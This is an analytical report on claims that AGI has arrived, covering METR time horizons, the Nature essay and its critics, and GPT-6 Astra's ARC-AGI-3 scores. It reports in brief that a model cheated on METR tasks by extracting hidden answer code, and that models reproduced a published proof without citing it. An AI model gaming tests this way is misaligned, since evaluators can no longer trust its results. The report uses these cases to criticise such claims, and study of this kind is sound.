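People may trust language models more than they should. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in the trade publication R&D World, says the models benefit from the Eliza effect, the tendency to treat a program as if it had human-like abilities. If he is even partly right, people's reliance on a model reflects this tendency as well as the model's abilities. Reliance is better evidence of ability where mistakes show up at once, because people would soon stop using a tool that failed them, such as a map that sent them to the wrong town.

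Flint's criterion makes more sense as advice about when to start a company. He thinks a start-up needs technology that makes a product possible, costs that make it affordable, and customers who are used to the idea. He considers the last the hardest to predict. Online booking sites existed from the mid-1990s, yet the United States still had 124,000 travel agents in 2000. By 2012 it had 65,000. What Flint calls functional AGI is mostly this kind of change in customers' habits, which investors want to spot early.

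### A billion dollars, but not forever

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." He was using Fridman's definition, which Fortune called "very unusual". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Fridman had asked about an AI that could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth billions of dollars. Huang replied that this was possible, adding, "You said billion, and you didn't say forever."

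Huang had in mind an agent that makes an app which goes viral, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then dies away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. That caveat is honest, but it leaves out most of what made Fridman's question interesting. Running a company means dealing with the competitors, lawsuits and staff that follow early success. A short-lived hit also depends on luck, as the million-dollar test did. Huang defended the word "achieved" by saying that such a company was possible, which is a weaker claim.

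### What a time horizon measures

Sequoia relies more on measurement. It concedes that agents invent facts, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes go "confidently down exactly the wrong path". In January it guessed that they could work reliably for about 30 minutes, but it expected rapid improvement based on a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. In a simplified form:

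success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

Here t is the human time, H is the 50 percent horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80 percent horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50 percent ones, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. For an invented agent with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours, the curve then gives:

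| Time a person needs | Agent's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2.3 minutes | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 92% |
| 96 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

The 50 and 80 percent horizons are so far apart because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. An agent can fail some short tasks and still complete much longer ones. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who could tell in advance which tasks it would reliably complete could delegate a good deal more than "50 percent" suggests.

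The figures at the top of the table are guesswork. METR (2026) says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord finds that another type of curve fits almost as well as METR's but makes the 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long.

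A time horizon measures how much human labour a task replaces, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much sooner than people do. Sequoia's essay doesn't clearly separate human time from agent time. The 31 minutes in the recruiting story are the agent's own working time, METR's chart uses human time, and the essay doesn't specify which it means by "~30 minutes". If that figure is human time, a search that would take a recruiter all day is well outside the range Sequoia considers reliable.

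Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If Sequoia's 30 minutes are human time, its forecast starts at the point where difficulty begins to rise steadily.

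### How small errors add up

The compounding errors that make long freelance projects hard also affect very reliable agents. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right, but can't repair its mistakes, has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps correctly.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Under that model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour ones. Ord has since changed his mind, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the chance of failure per minute falls as tasks get longer. It falls faster for people than for agents, so a person with the same 50 percent horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks. The falling rate doesn't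 prove that agents recover from their mistakes, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

Iteration greatly improves the agent's chance of finishing a long task. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand is fatal, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Its chance of completing a thousand steps is 37 percent, so it can take on jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success, without getting any better at the individual steps. The revised version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This is good support for Sequoia's decision to treat iteration as the missing ingredient.

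But an agent can only fix a mistake if it can find out that it made one. A coding agent can run the program and read the error message. The recruiting agent had no similar feedback, because the founder wouldn't know for months whether he had hired the right person.

Sometimes a system rejects the available evidence. In *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI entrepreneur Lewis Liu describes asking ChatGPT and other tools about the Greenland crisis of January 2026 and showing them a screenshot of its Wikipedia page. They answered that the crisis was invented, and ChatGPT kept responding that he should relax even after he cited real news sources. This is one person's test on one topic, but taking more steps wouldn't have helped once the system had ruled out the right answer.

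### Longer tasks, but weaker judgment

By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming inadequate for measuring the best agents. In January METR reported that only 5 of its 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times, and it came to regard any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. In June it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

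The cheating is awkward for Sequoia, which says that how an AI reaches a result matters less than whether it does. A model that finds the answer key has figured something out, but only in the sense that an accountant who balances the books by inventing a sale has.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some that need judgment. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR found GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The "week" is approximate because most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

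Sequoia had assumed a doubling every seven months and forecast reliable day-long work by 2028. Getting from 30 minutes to eight hours takes four doublings, or 28 months at that rate. At the newer rate it takes a little over 14 months, which would move the date to the spring of 2027.

The agents did worse when no program could check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests its researchers might use, and the staff found none useful. Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. But Faisal says that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

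Companies have begun to publish results from real work as well. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

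In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam calculates from company data that the 80 percent horizon on real research work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap may arise because METR times professionals who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. His figures are still below the 30 minutes that Sequoia had suggested ten months earlier. An agent might well last longer at ordinary office work than at AI research, which is hard, but AI research is also the work that these companies' own staff know best how to delegate.

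### Objections and replies

Defenders of the agents reply that people are unreliable too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks at which an AI is more reliable than the human testers. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and agents would match people in about 2026 or 2027, though this estimate is very uncertain. Comparing agents with people is fair, since employers don't expect new recruits to succeed 99 percent of the time. But METR says its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so the comparison probably makes people look worse than they are.

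Most of Sequoia's evidence also comes from programming. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. Those results are from 2025, and newer models will do better, but METR still expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Sequoia calls coding agents "the first example" and says more are on the way. That may be true, but it makes part of the claim that AGI is here now a forecast.

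The essay's other examples have a similar problem. It says you will soon be able to "hire" an agent, and lists Harvey for legal work, Juicebox for recruiting and XBOW for testing computer security. Products that each do one job are odd evidence for *general* intelligence. Sequoia could answer that the underlying models are general and each company adds its own harness. Liu likes the essay's emphasis on agents that do things rather than just talk, but objects that it never tells people when to trust them.

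He also points out that Sequoia is a major investor in OpenAI. Grady and Sonya Huang say that they are investors, but their essay doesn't mention the stake when it lists GPT-5.2 among the agents you can hire. The stake is a reason to check their claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. In February 2026, a programmer reached a similar conclusion in *AGI is Here*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He called the latest models "minimum viable AGI" because they could reason, plan, pursue goals and at least attempt most things a person can do. One reader replied that he mostly used them for coding, where they were strongest.

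### What a buyer can do with it

The definition sets no threshold, but a buyer may not need one. Buyers want to know whether an agent can do the particular work they have, and the success rate that makes an agent useful varies greatly from task to task.

Suppose a person can do a task for $100 and never fails. An agent can attempt it for $5, somebody can check the result for $15, and the person does the task whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, the average cost is 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 100 = $40. At 50 percent it is $70, and at 20 percent it is $100, the same as using the person alone. Now suppose that nobody can check the result and a mistake costs $50,000. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time then costs 5 + 0.01 × 50,000 = $505 on average. It would have to succeed more than 99.8 percent of the time to cost less than the person.

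Sequoia's definition is useful for encouraging the first buyer to try an agent, since little is lost if it fails. It is dangerous for the second if "AGI is here" persuades them to skip that calculation. The first buyer could reasonably say that the agent figures things out, and the second that it doesn't, even though they use the same software. The definition gives no way to decide which of them is right about whether it is AGI.

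## Whether good performance is enough to show general intelligence

Buyers only need to know whether an agent can do their own work. In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego made the broader claim in *Nature* that the performance of language models already shows general intelligence. Their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), drew replies from critics who accept many of the results but reject the conclusion.

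### The argument and its premises

The argument has roughly four premises:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody can do everything.
3. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, so we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
4. Current language models perform well enough, in enough fields, to pass by that standard.

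If all four are true, AGI exists. The definition is ambiguous, because no single person can do almost everything that people can do collectively, but Chen and colleagues compare the models with individuals. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the essay for their university, reports that they want ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), and strong performance within each (depth). They set no exact threshold. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they think any threshold would be arbitrary but that we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

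Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is the Turing test and ordinary conversation. Other researchers at San Diego found in March 2025 that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues claim only the first two tiers for current models. Passing both would be strong evidence of breadth and depth, but it would mostly show what a system can do when it is tested. Ledger, the insurance system, might pass both even though it forgets each day's lessons.

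Chen and colleagues allow a generally intelligent system to make mistakes, since experts do. They don't require it to have every ability, since no person does and an octopus can control its eight arms in ways we can't. They also don't require it to work like a human brain or be better than people. Dropping these requirements is reasonable and removes several bad arguments against AGI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) likewise expects AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. Judging such a system only by its worst answers will underrate it.

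### How they answer the usual objections

When critics object that models invent facts, Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. That's true, but people can often tell where their knowledge is weak. A commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor could say roughly which questions she might get wrong, while a language model's errors are much harder to predict.

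Another objection is that a language model has no body. Chen and colleagues consider this demand for a body a human bias. They mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien who talks to us by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter, replied that Chen and colleagues had defined AGI by what humans can do, and that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. They could fix this by limiting their definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did.

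Some critics say that an AI system can't understand anything without a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having such a model only requires the ability to say what would happen if things were different. A system that correctly predicts that a glass would survive a fall onto a pillow but not onto concrete has some of that ability, however it stores the information.

Autonomy matters more for this report's question because full AGI requires it. Chen and colleagues accept that current models rarely start anything unless a user asks. They compare these models with the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when consulted. Such an oracle would be autonomous in one sense, because it could solve a new problem without help, but it wouldn't choose its own problems or act on its answers.

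Chen and colleagues' weakest reply is to the objection that language models need far more examples than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true, but if both took up Go, most people would expect the one who learned chess in a year to do better, because they would consider that player more intelligent.

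### An earlier version from 2023

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reached the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. Earlier programs did only the tasks their engineers had chosen. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. ChatGPT and its rivals could do things nobody had trained them to do. For example, a user could invent the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for examples.

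This ability is called in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from its prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought it especially important because it extends what a model can do from tasks in its training data to any task a user can describe. They also listed generality across topics, tasks, languages, and types of input such as images and sound. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that training on one task could produce all this because predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, which a program can also use for other things.

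Agüera y Arcas and Norvig didn't claim that the models of 2023 were reliable. Those models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was very slow by later standards but that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguish empirical from prescriptive criticism. An empirical critic predicts that a method won't work, and is refuted if it does. A prescriptive critic demands that a system have a particular internal design as well as pass a test. They reject prescriptive criticism because they think passing a good test should be enough, and that people should improve a bad test. But they concede that exams are often bad tests for models. A person who passes a law exam can usually do a range of related things, whereas developers may have trained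 a model on exactly the kinds of question in the exam.

About a week later, Marcus (2023) rejected their claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. When Chen and colleagues revived it, he responded again, this time with two co-authors.

### Benchmarks and transfer

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that Chen and colleagues mistake statistical approximation for intelligence. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers have strong financial reasons to train for them. Even the Turing test is easy to game. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a study in which medical models kept giving accurate answers when important information was missing but became unstable when researchers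 changed the cases slightly. This suggests the models were using some shortcut.

Two minds can produce the same answer in different ways. In 1964 psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the pigeons could then do it with new photographs. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, language models and human volunteers rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings. This experiment is better evidence than the pigeon study that similar answers can come from different processes, because the difference it found would matter in other tasks.

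Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and say that few companies report meaningful returns. But companies can be slow to use a capable technology, and two of the cited studies of which jobs AI can do date from 2023. Chen and colleagues also don't count profitability as part of intelligence.

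### Whether the meaning of AGI has changed

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that others later weakened it to mean benchmark results or economically useful work.

The early definitions only partly support the view that good performance is enough to show general intelligence. Voss, Pennachin and Goertzel all made learning part of the definition, so exam results alone wouldn't have met any of their definitions. But the emphasis on work dates back to the term's first use, when Gubrud applied it to machines that could take over human jobs.

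Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the original standard, but it gives their argument little support. It defines intelligence rather than AGI, and although it requires breadth, it doesn't depend on how an agent gets its results. Legg and Hutter therefore agree with Chen and colleagues that performance is enough.

People have also moved the boundary in the other direction. Musser says the field used to redefine intelligence whenever programs beat humans at something like chess or Go, to keep humans and machines apart. A fairer complaint against Chen and colleagues is that they leave out autonomy and treat efficient learning as optional, although some of the people who popularized the term cared about both.

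### Testing models on new and altered problems

Experiments could settle part of this dispute. If models mostly repeat what they saw in training, they should do badly on problems that don't resemble it. There is good evidence that this kind of repetition makes some high scores misleading. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes experiments that hid one of the answer options in questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. Leading commercial models reconstructed the missing option far more often than chance would predict, so they had probably seen the questions before. Their scores are therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence, although the models might have done well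 without having seen the questions.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) looked for tasks that developers would have had little reason to train for. They wrote 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classical algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in five deliberately strange programming languages. These included Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and Shakespeare, in which programs look like the dialogue of a play. The code-sharing site GitHub had about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, a mainstream language, and only 11 labelled as Shakespeare.

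The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the strange languages, the best result was nine problems (11 percent), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, even though the models had the full documentation in their prompts. Adding three worked examples raised their accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, even when it could run its programs, see the errors and try again up to five times.

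The result seriously challenges the view that a model can learn whatever you describe to it. But Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are hard by design, so unfamiliarity isn't the only cause. A fair comparison would give the same manual and five attempts to human programmers who had never seen the languages. Many of them might also fail the harder problems. The experiment also didn't give the models days to practise or let them build tools to translate Python into the new language, as a sensible programmer might.

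An experiment in mathematics also supports Chen and colleagues. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved during their research but never published. Several commercial models had already failed all ten in preliminary tests with a 30-minute limit. In the main test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems built by academic teams had up to 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

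For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a proof that was essentially correct or needed only minor revisions, though no single system necessarily solved all seven. One proof, about equations with random terms, took a different approach from the human solution and impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

The referees also found support for the sceptics. The systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published work, and often explained routine steps in great detail while explaining little of the hardest one. Three systems solved the second problem by adapting a proof that its author had published for a similar problem. Several of the solutions to the second problem borrowed his wording, sometimes line by line, without citing him.

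Adapting a proof is still a kind of transfer, and mathematicians do it all the time. The two experiments suggest that models can transfer what they have learned to nearby problems and sometimes further, but may fail badly when both the problem and the tools are unfamiliar. People also do worse the further they get from what they know. Nobody has used these two tests to measure how much faster models get worse than people do.

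Another test is whether a model can still solve a problem after small changes to it. According to The Yale Review, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. All the models they tested did substantially worse. The best models have since become harder to confuse. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of alteration to problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, mostly by distorting how the text looked or was arranged. GPT-5.4's performance fell by an average of 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 percent, while some models with publicly available weights scored zero on certain distortions. The critics' old examples of fragility therefore shouldn't count for much against the best models. But a model that recognised an old competition problem despite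 the distortion would also do well, so this test can't rule out memorisation.

Neither kind of test fully answers Joscha Bach's objection that a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from far less reading. He also objects to the huge amount of computing power that current systems use even for simple questions. Chen and colleagues could reply that evolution gave people a head start, which makes human "training data" hard to count fairly. That's a good reason not to compare a child's total with a model's, but a trained model should still learn its *next* skill efficiently. Chollet's measure assesses this, and the three worked examples in Sharma and Chopra's experiment gave the models a small chance to show it.

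### Written notes and changed weights

Continual learning, which means learning after training has ended, makes the disagreement easier to see. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson said that a language model's learning is in the past. He said agents became much more useful once they could remember things by writing them down, but he wondered whether AGI would need a model that keeps learning.

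Brockman cares whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) or by keeping a scratchpad of notes. He added that two years earlier people would have said agents needed to take in extremely long texts at once, but notes and shorter texts had turned out to work "unreasonably" well.

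His answer is much more convincing for a whole system than for a model by itself. Suppose Ledger, instead of a claims handler, now writes the file of drone rules after reading each day's claims, and rereads it every morning. The network hasn't changed, but the whole system has learned something and kept it. If people can count a company's harness as part of the product when judging whether the product can complete a job, they should also count it when judging whether the product can remember one.

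Still, notes might not hold everything that a trainee learns. Rules are easy to write down, but it's harder to describe why a claim looks suspicious, and an experienced handler may not know how she can tell. Thompson and Brockman didn't mention an experiment that compares the two methods, but one could give three copies of Ledger the same 200 drone claims, each with its eventual outcome. The first copy keeps nothing, the second writes its own notes, and engineers update the weights of the third every night. All three then assess new drone claims, along with claims about pavement delivery robots, which none of them has seen. Human trainees do the same work for comparison.

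If the copy with notes improves as much as the copy with changed weights, on both the robots and the drones, Brockman is right that the mechanism is a detail, at least for this kind of work. If the copy with notes learns the rules but stays bad at spotting fraud, the notes are missing something important. The experiment should also run long enough to show whether the file becomes too long or muddled to use. Sharma and Chopra's result is a reason to doubt that notes are enough, since a manual and a few examples didn't make up for a lack of training. But the models hadn't written those notes themselves, and three examples are far fewer than two hundred claims.

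David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory. We don't usually say that such patients have lost general intelligence, and this is a further difficulty for people who think AGI requires continual learning. Someone like Voss could answer that we judge these patients partly by a lifetime of earlier learning, and that we do recognise the loss as serious. But that answer makes lasting learning a matter of degree, so a system with useful notes should get some credit too.

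### Why the critics wouldn't all accept the same evidence

Most of the disagreement is about whether we should judge machines by the same evidence we accept for people. There are two ways to argue that we shouldn't, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues use both.

The same exam result is arguably weaker evidence when it comes from a machine, because, as The Yale Review points out, tests for humans assume the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet. That's a good objection to particular scores, but better tests can answer it. Chen and colleagues could accept it and still win the argument if the models did well on enough unfamiliar problems.

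The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in the Daily Nous comments that intelligence is partly a matter of how a system produces its answers, so no performance would be enough to show it. He imagines a lookup table so large that it contains a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks we attribute intelligence to other people because we have good reason to believe that they do roughly what we do. Computers came about in a very different way, and he thinks this is relevant evidence and that considering it is not bias.

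*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) suggests a way to exclude the table without requiring a human-like process. A system knows a domain if it can keep producing independent answers as the domain grows while the system stays the same size. A table for multiplying any two two-digit numbers needs 8,100 entries, and one for three-digit numbers needs 810,000, but the method children learn at school works for both. This criterion is sensible and allows for very alien kinds of intelligence. Accepting it also means accepting part of Maudlin's point, because you have to know something about the system as well as its answers.

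*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) requires more than good performance. Its criterion covers how a system works, including whether it tries and revises ideas, works on something over time, and has confidence that matches its accuracy. The paper says that current agents with memory "only display" the persistence it requires. If a system that revises its work for months merely displays persistence, the paper needs to explain what a machine would have to do to have it.

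The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci goes further. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he describes Chen and colleagues' argument as an inference to the best explanation, meaning that we should believe whatever best explains what we observe. Intelligence is the best explanation we have for what people do. But in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) says we already have a sufficient explanation for what language models do, which is that engineers built them to predict text. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

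That standard seems impossible for any machine to meet, since a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does. The fact that engineers trained a network to predict text also doesn't explain how it found a new proof, just as the fact that evolution favours reproduction doesn't explain how a mathematician found one. Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature essay, says that we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

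Experiments could change the minds of critics who doubt the benchmark scores, but probably not Maudlin's. If a model learned a strange programming language from its manual and kept improving at an unfamiliar job over several months, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would lose much of their argument about benchmarks. They would then have to decide whether they agree with Maudlin that even this performance doesn't show general intelligence.

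## One model judged by each definition: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within a week two of the industry's best-known executives had suggested that AGI was here. Neither used any of the definitions in the previous sections. Astra is still a good model to try them on, because outsiders published test results for it straight away and it did very well on some tests and much worse on others.

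### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman made his claim at a press briefing before the launch, according to an account from the technology site The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer (the deal with Microsoft had dropped it in April). He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era".

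The headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) attributed the claim to OpenAI as a company, although Brockman had avoided a formal declaration. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's words as a claim about history, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era. His reading seems right, but it makes the claim very hard to check, because people can only agree that an era has begun some time afterwards.

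Brockman was vaguer still in his Stratechery interview, recorded before the announcement. He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) attributes a firmer statement to him, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but the interview it links to doesn't contain those words.

Four months earlier, at an event run by Sequoia in April, one of the firm's partners asked Brockman whether he agreed with its claim that AGI had functionally arrived. According to the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he answered that OpenAI has a formal definition, but that everyone has their own intuitions about AGI, and that in his view "we're about 80% of the way there". He praised the models' ability to write software but didn't explain what the 80 percent referred to.

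Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" on X and added that 400,000 graphics processors were "coming online next", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*. Nvidia sells those processors, so Huang had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic. He had also said in March that AGI had been achieved, in answer to a question about an AI that could start a billion-dollar company.

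As AGI Society points out, neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a test he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, a list of ten tasks discussed below.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence that Astra can learn something unfamiliar comes from the third version of Chollet's puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

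One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to discover which object they control, notice how the patrols move, work out that guards are dangerous, and then use all this in later levels that add complications. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go", so that general knowledge wouldn't help. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public ones helps less.

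ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions the AI took with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among people who completed that level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1 percent. One that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a limit. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, since the first is a tutorial that a player might pass by luck. This is how an invented agent would score on a game with five levels:

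| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 4.03 |

Its score for the game is 4.03 ÷ 15, or 27 percent, even though it completed four of the five levels. So a model could solve every game and still score 63 percent if it took about 26 percent more actions than people needed.

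Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore doesn't describe an average score, and an ordinary person wouldn't necessarily finish them all. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) uses ARC Prize's published game logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public set, though OpenAI had an interest in a low estimate.

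When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on 55 of the private games with two harnesses. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
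| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, it keeps only the notes a model writes in its visible reply. If Astra works out in its private reasoning that a patrol always turns left at a wall but doesn't write that in its reply, it has to work it out again on the next turn. OpenAI had complained about this in July while testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and added that the harness dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters.

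The provider adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With both, Sol's score on the public games had risen from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, which suggests that its main difficulty with the standard harness was retaining information. Oddly, with the standard harness Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because a model that can't reason privately has to reason in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

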